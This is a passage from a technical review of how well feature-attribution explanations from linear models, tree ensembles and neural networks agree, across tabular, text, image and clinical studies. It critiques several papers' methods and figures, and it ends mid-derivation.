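Thackshanaramana used 24 public datasets from fields such as medicine, lending, criminal justice and physics, with between 208 and 45,211 rows each. In the main experiment, a logistic regression and four tree ensembles were trained on each dataset with default settings and three random seeds, for a total of 360 models. Three of the ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) are boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The fourth, a random forest, averages trees trained independently. On average, the tree ensembles were right on about 82% of test cases and the logistic regression on 79%.

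Thackshanaramana kept only the test cases that all five models labelled the same way, computed SHAP values for every model, and correlated them for each of the ten pairs of models. This produced 93,510 comparisons across 9,351 cases.

| Pair of models | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of boosted trees | 0.71–0.73 |
| Random forest and boosted trees | 0.59–0.61 |
| Logistic regression and any tree ensemble | 0.40–0.43 |

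Overall, tree–tree pairs averaged 0.676 and tree–linear pairs 0.415. Across all pairs, 35.4% of comparisons fell below 0.5 and 18.0% fell below 0.3. Other linear models agree with trees about as poorly as logistic regression does. Thackshanaramana tried six linear models with different loss functions and penalties, and they correlated at 0.76 to 0.83 with one another and at 0.39 to 0.47 with the trees.

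None of these models was a neural network. A second experiment added multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks people most often use on tabular data, and compared them with two tree ensembles and two linear models.

| Pair of models | Mean Spearman correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear–linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree–tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Network–network | 0.552 | 34.4% |
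| Linear–tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Network–tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear–network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana emphasises that models of the same class agree better than models of different classes. The difference is clear for linear models and trees but small for networks, which agreed with linear models at 0.509 and with other networks at 0.552. A correlation of 0.5 between a network and a logistic regression therefore might not rise much if a second network replaced the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana suspects that variation between training runs is the cause, and calls the result a limitation of explaining agreement by model class.

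A standard correction gives a rough idea of how much the two classes differ once this variation is set aside. It divides the correlation between two noisy measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a measure's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. For linear models and networks this gives

$$\frac{0.509}{\sqrt{0.827\times 0.552}}\approx 0.75.$$

The same calculation gives about 0.81 for networks and trees and 0.68 for linear models and trees. By this estimate, the typical network is rather more like a tree ensemble than a linear model, but not very far from either. These numbers are approximate because the calculation applies the correction to averages over many datasets, and because the linear pairs and tree pairs include different algorithms rather than repeats of the same one.

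### Weak points in the experiments

Two models can give a case the same label but different scores, and SHAP explains the scores. If the models gave every possible row the same score, their SHAP values would also be identical under the same explainer settings. Any real disagreement between SHAP values therefore means that the scores differ somewhere, either on the case itself or on the altered rows that SHAP uses. The experiments show that models can have different attributions when their labels match, but they don't show that this can happen when their scores are nearly the same.

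Thackshanaramana also used different explainers, TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. The study's proofs describe TreeSHAP as conditional but use the marginal formula for linear models. Sarpong and Commey warn that conditional and marginal SHAP can contradict each other when features are correlated, as they often are in real tables. The common SHAP software also explains boosted trees in log-odds by default, but random forests in probabilities. These mismatches mostly affect tree–linear pairs, so they probably make the gap in agreement between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs look larger than it is.

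Sampling error in KernelSHAP is a less likely cause. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* ranked the features of one logistic regression with KernelSHAP and again with the exact formula for linear models. The two rankings correlated at 0.982 and had the same top five.

Thackshanaramana also repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME, which treats every model in the same way. Agreement averaged 0.658 for tree–tree pairs and 0.580 for tree–linear pairs, a gap of 0.078, which is less than a third of the gap with SHAP. Thackshanaramana says the gap is smaller because LIME fits a linear model to everything and so hides some differences between model classes. Two models trained on the same table also share LIME's binning errors, which could hide more of these differences. But part of the shrinkage could also come from using a single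 explainer, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

Thackshanaramana considers a controlled test on 20 datasets the central result. All models in a comparison were trained on the same rows. Explanations from two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. Explanations from XGBoost and logistic regression had a mean correlation of 0.369, and 61.9% of these comparisons fell below 0.5. Thackshanaramana concludes that the whole gap is due to model class, with no contribution from training variation.

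The perfect score probably has a simpler explanation, which is that changing the seed did not change the model. A seed matters only if training involves some random choice. By default, every XGBoost tree uses all the rows and columns, according to the documentation, so there is no sampling for the seed to change and the two "different" models are almost certainly the same. Multi-threading and the order in which the computer adds up numbers can still cause tiny differences, according to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but these would rarely reorder the features. A fairer test would compare XGBoost models trained on different samples of the rows, or turn on random sampling. For networks the seed sets the starting weights, so the XGBoost result does not carry over to them.

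Tree–linear agreement also varies between experiments: it was 0.415 in the main experiment, 0.369 in the controlled test and 0.525 in the experiment with networks. The choice of models does not explain the last figure, since no linear model in the main experiment averaged above 0.47 against the trees. The datasets or cases were probably different. In the experiment with networks, the only one that measured both kinds of agreement, linear models agreed about as well with networks (0.509) as with trees (0.525). Comparing 0.509 with the main experiment's 0.415 would wrongly suggest that linear models agree better with networks than with trees.

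Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The accuracies listed for the 24 datasets average 0.90, but none of the five models averages above 0.83. The six tree–tree correlations average 0.660, not the reported 0.676, although every pair contributed the same number of cases. These discrepancies don't undermine the broad pattern, but they are a reason to give little weight to differences of a few hundredths, such as that between 0.509 and 0.552.

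### The dataset matters more than the pair of models

Agreement varied widely between datasets. It was below 0.5 in 12.3% of comparisons on banknote-authentication, which has four measurements from images of banknotes, and in 61.4% on CNAE-9, which has 856 word counts from descriptions of companies. The low share on banknote-authentication reflects real agreement, because about 79% of random rankings of four features would fall below 0.5.

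Thackshanaramana fitted a statistical model that gives each dataset its own average level of agreement. The variance between datasets was 0.074, and the remaining variance was 0.045. The gap of 0.261 between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs corresponds to a variance of only about 0.016. These components add up to more than the variance of all the comparisons, 0.086, so their exact shares are uncertain. Still, they suggest that the dataset predicts agreement much better than whether the pair included a linear model, which is hard to reconcile with the title *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*.

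The number of features accounts for only about 6% of the variance in agreement (correlation −0.251), although tree–linear agreement fell to 0.287 on datasets with more than 50 features. Thackshanaramana's explanation, accompanied by a theorem, is that some datasets contain interactions that trees can learn but linear models cannot.

### Two cases: income and reoffending

The most extreme disagreement that Thackshanaramana reports is on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In 199 of 200 cases that XGBoost and logistic regression labelled the same way, their lists of the top three features differed by at least one feature. XGBoost consistently ranked marital status, relationship (a person's role in the household) and occupation highest, while logistic regression tended to rank years of education, sex and age highest. An auditor checking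 for sex discrimination would therefore find sex among the main reasons for logistic regression's predictions but not for XGBoost's.

XGBoost's three features are all unordered categories, while the logistic regression's are two numbers and a feature with two values. This would be expected if the categories had been turned into arbitrary numbers, such as 0 for divorced, 2 for married and 6 for widowed. A tree can isolate the married people by cutting on both sides of 2. A logistic regression has one weight for the whole column, so it must treat the step from 0 to 2 as half the size of the step from 2 to 6, which makes marital status nearly useless to it. Thackshanaramana also lists the mushroom data as having 22 features, which suggests the same encoding. That is the number of raw columns, and since all of them are categories, splitting them into yes/no columns would produce over a hundred.

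If this is right, much of the disagreement on Adult comes from how the data was prepared, and a logistic regression with a separate yes/no column for each category might agree with XGBoost much better. Other interpretable models do use marital status on this dataset. In *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations*, Mahya and Fürnkranz (2023) trained an additive model with interaction terms on Adult, and marital status was among its important features. They also trained a rule learner, and the first condition in every rule they print for high earners is that the person is married.

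On COMPAS, 39.7% of comparisons fell below 0.5. Thackshanaramana reports that the main reason for a high-risk prediction changes from prior convictions in XGBoost to age in logistic regression. It is unclear how general this is, because the percentages given for this change, 38% and 42%, are also the attributions for a single defendant. The reported correlation for that defendant is 0.30, but the printed weights for the four features that appear in both lists give 0.6, which is too high to count as substantial disagreement under the study's cutoff. The top reason still changes in this example, and a defendant might care about that more than the correlation.

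Across the whole study, the two models' top-three lists differed by at least one feature in 76.8% of comparisons and had no feature in common in 8.0%. The two models therefore usually shared one or two of their top three features. For tree–linear pairs, the lists differed in 87.6% of comparisons.

### A reliability score for single cases

Thackshanaramana proposes a score that estimates, for one case $x$, whether a different model would give a similar explanation. It requires several models that give $x$ the same label, and it averages the correlations between their attributions over all pairs:

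$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi_i(x),\phi_j(x)\bigr).$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\phi_i(x)$ is the list of attributions from model $i$. Thackshanaramana suggests reporting an explanation with confidence if $R$ is above 0.7, treating it as tentative if $R$ is between 0.5 and 0.7, and not relying on any single explanation if $R$ is below 0.5. $R$ was 0.38 for the defendant in the COMPAS example.

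To test the score, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four of the five models and checked whether the fifth agreed. It did in 89.2% of cases with $R$ above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases with $R$ below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets as the test, so the score could well perform worse on new data. Thackshanaramana describes it as a heuristic without guarantees.

A more serious problem is that four of the five models are tree ensembles, which account for six of the ten pairs. If the four ensembles agree perfectly and the logistic regression is uncorrelated with all of them, $R$ is 0.6, or "moderate agreement". If the logistic regression instead has a correlation of just 0.3 with each ensemble, $R$ rises to 0.72 and the explanation counts as reliable. When the logistic regression is the model left out, the score contains no information about linear models. A high $R$ from this collection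 therefore mostly means that tree ensembles agree with one another. For a single network and a single reference model, $R$ is their Spearman correlation. A more useful version for this comparison would include several networks and several interpretable models, and report the average correlation within each group separately from the average between the groups.

### Networks of different sizes on freight data

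A more recent experiment avoids the problem of mixed explainers by applying the same version of KernelSHAP, with the same settings, to all six of its models. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) predicted whether shipments of medical supplies would travel by air rather than by truck or ship. Their data covered 5,964 shipments and 47 features, including a yes/no column for each of 38 destination countries. They trained a logistic regression, two tree ensembles and three networks: one with two hidden units, one with eight, and one with three layers of 64. They also checked KernelSHAP's results for the logistic regression against the exact formula and found almost no error.

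One study averaged the size of each feature's SHAP values over 100 test cases in each of 20 training runs. Correlations between the models' average rankings were high, from 0.83 to 0.98. But the models' top-five lists had a mean Jaccard overlap of only 0.44, about the same as two lists that share three features. The number of shared features ranged from one to all five, depending on the pair of models. The full rankings agreed so well mainly because every model gave little weight to most of the 47 features.

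The models split into two groups, with neural networks in both. The two small networks resembled the logistic regression, with much of their attribution on destination countries, especially Nigeria and Zambia, and on the type of product. The large network resembled the tree ensembles, which relied more on quantity, unit price, weight and value. Test accuracy was 84.3% for the logistic regression, 83.3% and 84.4% for the small networks, 85.0% for the large one and just under 87% for the tree ensembles. The large network was therefore less than one percentage point more accurate than the logistic regression, but it relied mainly on clearly different features. For this dataset, whether a network agrees with logistic regression depends on which network one trains.

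Balfaqih and Arief also checked that the models relied on the top features. Replacing the five features that SHAP ranked highest with their mean values changed the predicted probability by an average of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. Errors in the explanations are therefore unlikely to account for the split between the two groups.

### When models share only the top feature

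A moderate correlation between models' feature rankings can come from a single obvious feature. In *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026) trained 21 models, including linear models and networks, on 96 electrospinning experiments, in which an electric field draws a polymer solution into very thin fibres. The models predicted fibre diameter from four settings: solution concentration, voltage, flow rate and distance to the collector. Concentration ranked first in all 21 models. The mean correlation between the models' rankings was 0.584, which Mahdian and colleagues describe as moderate agreement.

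That is close to what would happen if the models agreed on concentration and ranked the other three features at random. Three randomly ordered features have an average total squared rank difference of 4, so the expected correlation over all four is $1-(6\times4)/(4\times15)=0.6$. The study's top-three agreement, 0.778, is also exactly what this random ordering would produce, so on average the models agreed only about concentration.

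Rankings were more similar among tree models than between linear models and networks. The networks also predicted poorly on such a small dataset, so some of their disagreement with the linear models may reflect a failure to learn the task. Concentration is known to determine how thick the solution is, and its effect was apparently strong enough for any model to find.

### Clinical studies

Medical researchers often fit a logistic regression and a black-box model to the same patients, but few report a correlation between a network and a regression. Hajjar, Aldabbagh and Albaradei (2025) report one in *Interpretable Multi-Cancer Early Detection*. They trained seven models to distinguish 1,628 people with cancer from 390 without it, using the activity of genes in their blood platelets.

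The SHAP rankings of a network with one hidden layer correlated at 0.76 with those of the logistic regression and at 0.69 with those of a deeper network. The rankings of XGBoost and the random forest correlated at only 0.56. All of these models predicted about equally well. The pattern is the same as in Thackshanaramana's experiment with networks, but stronger, because the small network agreed more with the regression than with the deeper network.

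Hajjar and colleagues prepared the data in ways that may have helped the regression. They kept at most 300 genes, chosen because each one on its own differed between groups of patients, and a linear model can easily use such genes. They also removed genes that were strongly correlated with others, which left fewer interchangeable features. When they compared two rankings, they counted only genes with non-zero SHAP values in both models, so a gene that only one model used did not lower the score.

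Other clinical papers compare a black box's SHAP values with the regression's coefficients, which are a different kind of explanation. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy* shows how much this difference can matter, although its black boxes are tree ensembles, not networks.

| Comparison | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Regression coefficients and XGBoost SHAP | 0.77 |
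| Regression SHAP and XGBoost SHAP | 0.88 |
| Regression coefficients and random forest SHAP | 0.71 |
| Regression SHAP and random forest SHAP | 0.69 |
| Regression coefficients and regression SHAP | 0.85 |

The last row compares a logistic regression's standardised coefficients with the same model's SHAP values. The coefficients matched those values slightly less well than XGBoost's SHAP values did. Two models could therefore agree much more closely than a correlation of 0.77 between coefficients and SHAP values suggests. All three models had the same top six features, starting with microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits in the nodule).

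*Predicting resistance to fluoroquinolones among patients with rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis* compares a neural network, XGBoost and a logistic regression by permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance falls when one predictor is shuffled. The paper also reports odds ratios for the regression and SHAP values for the other two models, but does not treat these as directly comparable. Permutation importance puts all three models on one scale, and other clinical studies could easily use it too.

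Older clinical studies described similar differences but did not measure agreement between a network and a regression. In 2022, *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality* reported that four models distinguished survivors from patients who died about equally well, but their SHAP values for the same features differed. *Machine Learning Approaches for Hospital Acquired Pressure Injuries*, also from 2022, found strong correlations between the SHAP importances of a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost. But poor nutrition and moisture were highly important only in the regression, and smoking was more important in the two tree ensembles.

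Correlations in clinical studies tend to be higher than Thackshanaramana's, even for the same kinds of model. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, found correlations of 0.923 to 0.958 between tree ensembles on 615 patients. *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings* reports correlations of 0.67 to 0.86, and as in Thackshanaramana's study, the two boosted models agreed best with each other. The clinical figures are probably higher because these papers rank features by average importance, which hides differences that cancel out between patients, while Thackshanaramana correlates the attributions for each case. A clinician can use the average to see which blood tests matter in general, but it gives little assurance that two models' explanations would agree for an individual patient.

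### Comparing rules instead of feature rankings

Two earlier papers compare interpretable models with explanations of black boxes, but they score the explanations by how well they predict. In *Comparing explanations from glass-box and black-box machine-learning models*, Kuk, Bobek and Nalepa (2022) trained a decision tree and seven black boxes, including a neural network, on six small datasets. They used three explainers, Anchor, Lux and Lore, to turn the black boxes' predictions into if–then rules, then used those rules to classify test cases.

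The decision tree did better than the extracted rules on the banknote, iris and glass datasets. Anchor's rules were slightly better than the tree on the cancer and wine data, and considerably better on the *Titanic* passenger data. The results favour the explainers a little because Kuk and colleagues showed each explainer's best score over all the black boxes. Software faults also gave Lore some scores of zero. The comparison can help someone decide whether a black box is worth using, but it doesn't show whether the tree and the network used the same features, since two sets of rules can be equally accurate without sharing any features.

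Mahya and Fürnkranz addressed the question more directly by measuring fidelity, the share of cases on which an interpretable model gives the same label as the black box. In the comparison of rule sets, the black box was a random forest. They took one rule set from GLocalX, a surrogate method that combines explanations of single predictions into general rules, and the other from JRip, a rule learner trained only on the true labels.

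| Dataset | Fidelity of GLocalX, the surrogate | Fidelity of JRip, trained independently |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| German Credit | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| NHANES I (mortality) | 81.9% | 83.8% |
| COMPAS | 80.4% | 83.6% |

JRip matched the forest better than GLocalX did on every dataset, even without access to the forest, but it had the advantage of learning from 80% of the rows while GLocalX learned from 20%. Mahya and Fürnkranz ran a similar test with feature weights, comparing the additive model with MAPLE, which fits local linear models. They state that the additive model had higher accuracy and fidelity on all six datasets, but in their own figures MAPLE was more accurate on credit card fraud and had higher fidelity on the bank data. They also reduced the additive model to one weight per feature for this test, which discards its curves, so the scores are weak evidence about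 the additive model itself.

The result for JRip on Adult is more informative. JRip was right on 83.9% of cases. If the forest was right on about 85% and the two made their mistakes independently, they would agree about 74% of the time. They agreed 95.7% of the time, so they must have made mostly the same mistakes. Yet GLocalX, the surrogate that imitated the forest, matched it about as often with very different rules. In the examples Mahya and Fürnkranz print, GLocalX's rules identify high earners by age, working hours and capital gains, while JRip's start from marriage and add education, occupation or capital gains. Both sets of rules reproduce the forest's labels on more than nine cases in ten, so we cannot tell from fidelity alone which of them, if either, describes how the forest reached those labels.

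## How much depends on the network's architecture and its training run?

As the freight study showed, a network's size can determine whether it agrees with a reference model. The training run matters too. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce networks that predict equally well for different reasons. The broadest comparisons of architectures use text and image data.

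### Text classifiers

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, trained several kinds of text classifier on the same data. Their interpretable model was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each word a fixed weight, much like logistic regression. The black boxes were XGBoost and two networks. One was an LSTM that reads a text word by word, computes a weight for each word (its attention), and combines the weighted words into a prediction. The other was BERT, an early transformer that its makers had pretrained on a large amount of text.

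| | Yelp | SST | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | positive or negative review | positive or negative sentence | genuine or fake review |
| Average length in words and punctuation marks | 135 | 20 | 164 |
| Accuracy: SVM | 92.3% | 80.8% | 86.3% |
| Accuracy: XGBoost | 88.8% | 75.9% | 83.4% |
| Accuracy: LSTM | 93.9% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
| Accuracy: BERT | 95.5% | 92.2% | 90.9% |

For each test text, they listed the k most important words according to each model and calculated the Jaccard overlap of the lists, with k up to 10 (up to 5 on SST). They measured importance with LIME, SHAP, and each model's built-in measure, which was the size of the coefficient for the SVM, the average gain from splitting on a word for XGBoost, and attention for the two networks.

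On all three measures, the SVM and XGBoost were more similar to each other than to the networks. This differs from Thackshanaramana's tabular results, where linear models agreed with trees and with networks about equally well. One possible reason is that the SVM and XGBoost received unordered lists of words, while the networks received the words in sequence. The experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of this difference in input.

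Lai and colleagues show most of their overlaps as graphs, but they also print each model's top ten words for one Yelp review of a burrito restaurant. The counts of words shared between these lists are below.

| Pair of models | Shared words, built-in | Shared words, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 6 | 7 |
| SVM and LSTM | 5 | 6 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 4 | 5 |
| SVM and BERT | 1 | 3 |
| XGBoost and BERT | 1 | 4 |
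| LSTM and BERT | 5 | 4 |

The review has about 55 different words, so two random lists of ten would share 1.8 words on average. The SVM's and BERT's top-ten lists share fewer than that when words are ranked by the models' built-in measures, which are coefficients for the SVM and attention for BERT. Part of the low overlap probably comes from comparing these two different quantities. The first item on BERT's list is a full stop, which suggests that attention is a poor guide to what decides the prediction. Researchers were arguing at the time about whether attention explains predictions at all.

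LIME made different models look more alike, both in this review and across the datasets. Lai and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME depends only on a model's outputs, not on how it computes them. The models may behave more similarly than their internal weights suggest, or LIME's linear fits may hide some of the differences. LIME also had less information about the SVM, which outputs only a label. Lai and colleagues coded the two labels as 0.999 and 0.001, while the other models supplied real probabilities. For the burrito review, LIME's top ten words for the SVM include only five of the ten words with the largest coefficients.

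On SST, the built-in measures for XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than chance for the top one or two words. Two random choices of the top word in a sentence of 20 different words match only 5% of the time, so the two models almost never chose the same top word. An overlap below chance suggests that the models systematically favour different kinds of words, because noise alone would not push it that low. Lai and colleagues found no support for their expectation that models would agree best on the single most important word. On SST, the overlap mostly rose with k, the number of top words compared, partly because the chance overlap for a 20-word sentence also rises, from 0.05 at k = 1 to about 0.15 at k = 5.

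They also expected two models' explanations to share more words when the models predicted the same label. For the SVM and the LSTM, this was generally true on SST, but not on Yelp with LIME or on the deception data with any measure. The overlap was sometimes lower when the labels matched. The scoring may partly explain this, because it counts a word as shared even when it pushes the two models' predictions in opposite directions. The deception result also rests on few cases, since the accuracies imply that the SVM and the LSTM disagreed on at most about 60 of the 240 test reviews. Still, keeping only cases with matching labels, as some tabular studies do, may do little to make the explanations more similar.

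The three datasets differ in ways that probably affect agreement. BERT beat the SVM by 11.4 percentage points on SST, but by only 3.2 on Yelp and 4.6 on the deception data. On SST, BERT must therefore use information that the SVM lacks, so one would expect its reasons to differ. Longer texts usually had lower overlap, partly because chance overlap falls when there are more words to choose from for the same k places. On the deception data, different explanation methods applied to the same BERT model overlapped only slightly more than chance, so a low overlap between BERT and the SVM there is weak evidence that the two models reason differently.

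### An image classifier that adds up patches

A table has the same columns in every row, but a pixel has no fixed meaning from one photograph to the next, so a linear model on raw pixels makes a poor reference model. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built a better one, called BagNet, for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It works in three steps:

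1. **Small patches.** BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that each output of the last layer depends on only one small square of the image. They made versions with squares 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.
2. **Evidence.** The network converts each patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier converts these into a score for every category.
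3. **Averaging.** BagNet averages the scores over all patches and turns the averages into probabilities.

The score for category $c$ is therefore

$$\ell_c(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c\cdot h(x_p),$$

where $x_p$ is one of the $P$ patches, $h$ is the network that reads it, and $w_c$ holds the classifier's weights for the category. This is an additive model with patches in place of features. The contribution of each patch is known exactly, without an explainer, although the computation inside a patch is as hard to read as in any other network. For example, BagNet often recognises a tench, a large fish, by the fingers in front of it, because people in the photographs hold the fish up like a trophy.

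With 17-pixel patches, the correct category was among BagNet's top five guesses for 80.5% of images, about the same as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%. BagNet ignores where the patches are, so a network can reach this accuracy without using information about how an object's parts fit together.

Brendel and Bethge then tested whether ordinary networks also work roughly by adding up local evidence. They compared BagNet with four networks published between 2014 and 2017: VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. The number in each of those four names is the network's number of layers.

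The category scores of BagNet and VGG-16 had a correlation of 0.70 when BagNet used 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel patches and 0.88 with 33-pixel patches. Brendel and Bethge call this only a first hint, because similar outputs can come from different computations. BagNet and the other networks also tended to make more errors on the same categories.

Rearranging the patches of an image would not change BagNet's prediction. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on images altered by an algorithm that keeps local textures but destroys overall shapes, although many of the images became very hard for people to recognise. But the algorithm works by preserving statistics of a network's hidden layers, which may make the test easier for VGG-16. It doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, so there are no comparable results for them.

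**Interactions.** In a purely additive model, masking several distant patches together lowers the score by the sum of what each mask does alone:

$$\ell(x)-\ell\Bigl(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Bigr)=\sum_i\bigl(\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\bigr).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change made by mask $i$. Brendel and Bethge covered about a quarter of each image with separated square masks, filled with the image's average colour, and correlated the two sides of the equation across images. For VGG-16, they matched closely when the masks were more than about 30 pixels apart. The match was worse for the deeper and more accurate networks.

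They also checked whether the patches that matter to BagNet matter to the other networks. They masked the 100 most important patches of 8×8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and measured how much probability the network still gave to its original top category. A lower probability means the masked patches mattered more.

| Network | BagNet's evidence, 17-pixel patches | DeepLIFT on the network itself | Gradients of the network itself |
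|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 | 0.369 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 | 0.528 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 | 0.602 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 | 0.589 |

DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity with its activity on a baseline image, was the best of the four explainers in this test. BagNet's evidence came from a different model but still located each network's important squares better than DeepLIFT did. The one exception in the full results was BagNet with 33-pixel patches, which did slightly worse than DeepLIFT on VGG-16 (0.193 against 0.162).

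The masking test is weaker evidence of shared reasoning than it looks, because BagNet's strongest patches usually lie on the object, and covering the object would also harm a network that recognised it by its overall shape. The test also ranks the networks poorly. ResNet-152 kept the most probability under both BagNet's masks and DeepLIFT's, so it may simply be harder to disturb. The interaction test is more informative because it checks the defining property of an additive model. It supports Brendel and Bethge's conclusion that VGG-16 is the most like BagNet and that deeper networks such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 are the least.

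### The same network trained twice

For a fixed table and a fixed penalty on large weights, logistic regression has one best set of coefficients that any good algorithm will find, but networks have no such guarantee. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models trained on the same data can differ when training is random and the model class is not convex, which roughly means that averaging two models' parameters can give a worse model. Ordinary networks meet both conditions.

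Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured how much this changes explanations. They trained several architectures repeatedly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and one on chest X-rays with and without oedema (fluid in the lungs). Between runs they changed only the random seed, the order of the training images, or the dropout rate, which is the share of units that training switches off at random. They then computed SHAP values for each pair of trained models and asked a logistic regression to tell which of the two had produced a given explanation. If it was right with frequency $M$, the separability of the pair was

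$$S=2\,|M-0.5|,$$

and the consistency of the architecture was 1 minus the average separability. A classifier that can only guess gives a consistency of 100%, and one that is always right gives 0%.

| Model | Data | Accuracy on the task | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two hidden layers | MNIST | 98.1% | 7% |
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 99.4% | 0% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | MNIST | 99.1% | 22% |
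| DenseNet-121 | chest X-rays | 75.7% | 33% |
| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121s | chest X-rays | 80.8% | 34% |
| SVM with a nonlinear kernel | MNIST | 94.1% | 94% |

The paper's summary gives an average consistency of about 33% for identical models, but this figure is for the X-ray network. It means that the logistic regression could identify the source of an explanation about 83% of the time. Single networks on MNIST scored between 0% and 7%.

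These numbers don't show that the networks used different pixels. If one network's SHAP value for a single pixel were always slightly higher than the other's, a classifier could separate them perfectly, even if both networks ranked the pixels almost identically. The classifier can also miss real disagreement. If two networks gave opposite explanations for each image but produced the same overall mix of explanations, it would do no better than chance. The measure is therefore very good at detecting that two networks differ, but it can't be compared with a rank correlation.

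The SVM's high score is unsurprising, because training an SVM also has a single best solution, so changing the seed should hardly matter. Thackshanaramana's two XGBoost models probably agreed perfectly for a similar reason. The SVMs were not quite identical, since their accuracy varied by about 0.6 percentage points between runs.

Bensmail (2025), in *EvoXplain*, asked whether retraining a network produces a few distinct kinds of explanation. Bensmail used networks with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units on two tabular datasets, Adult and a breast cancer dataset with 569 tumours and 30 features. On Adult, Bensmail trained 200 networks on each of five splits of the data. The method averages each network's SHAP values over test cases with predicted probabilities near 0.5, scales the resulting vector to a standard length, and looks for clusters among the vectors.

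On the breast cancer data, all the networks formed a single cluster. On Adult, they formed two clusters in every split, although their accuracy was always about 85.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The reported entropies imply that the smaller cluster contained between 34% and 41% of the networks. In one cluster, capital gains had a strongly negative average attribution. In the other, its average attribution was weak, and those of age and marital status were more positive.

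Bensmail also compared two networks, one from each cluster, on the same person. Both gave a probability of 0.500, differing by only 0.0001, but capital gains counted strongly against a high income in one and only weakly in the other. Since the networks' scores match, and not just their labels, the different explanations must come from how the networks score the altered rows that SHAP uses.

The number of clusters is only a rough guide to how much the explanations differ. The method reports one cluster whenever it finds no clear division, so the explanations for the breast cancer data may still differ even though they don't split into groups. Two clusters can also be fairly close together. When Bensmail varied the penalty in a logistic regression on the breast cancer data, the explanations changed smoothly from one end of the range to the other, yet the method reported two clusters. It reported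 only one when the penalty was fixed. A reference model is therefore unique only once its settings are fixed, so a study should state them.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of randomness by training pools of 100 networks. The networks in a pool differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the data, only in the units that dropout switched off, or in all three. They used three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and simulated waveforms) and two image datasets. From each pool, they kept networks of nearly equal accuracy. When two of these networks predicted the same class for a case, the researchers compared the networks' top features.

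On the tabular datasets, networks with different initial weights generally shared the fewest top features. Varying everything at once gave similar results, while changing only the data order or the dropout usually left the explanations more alike. The overall pattern was the same for all four explainers. Watson and colleagues had found no clear difference between sources of randomness, but most of their networks already had agreement scores close to 0%, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

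The differences were smaller on images than on tabular data. The longer lists for images don't explain this, because two random lists of the top 10% share a tenth of their entries on average, whatever their length. Apicella and colleagues include more overlap by chance among several possible reasons, since the top 10% contains about 307 pixel values for an image but only a handful of columns for a table. The image networks had a different architecture from the tabular ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

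*Position* (2026) compared networks that differed only in their seeds, on a problem where the true gradients were known and mostly around 0.1. In some cases, the variance of the gradients between accurate networks exceeded 0.01, which is a standard deviation of more than 0.1. The variation between seeds in those cases was therefore as large as most of the true gradients.

### Why two networks are the right benchmark

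A rank correlation of 0.5 between a network's explanations and those of a logistic regression is hard to interpret without knowing how well the explanations of two networks trained on the same data agree. If the two networks correlate at 0.9, the logistic regression clearly differs from what the networks have in common. If they also correlate at only 0.5, the logistic regression may be no further from a network than another network is.

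The model behind the standard correction for noisy measures makes this more precise. Suppose that each network's attributions combine a part $c$ that is common to all training runs and a part $e$ that is peculiar to one run, all scaled to a variance of 1:

$$a=\sqrt{\rho}\,c+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e.$$

Two networks with separate, unrelated $e$ then have a correlation of $\rho$. A reference model $g$ has no connection with the random events of a particular network's training, so it can match only the common part, and its correlation with the network is

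$$\text{corr}(g,a)=\sqrt{\rho}\;\text{corr}(g,c).$$

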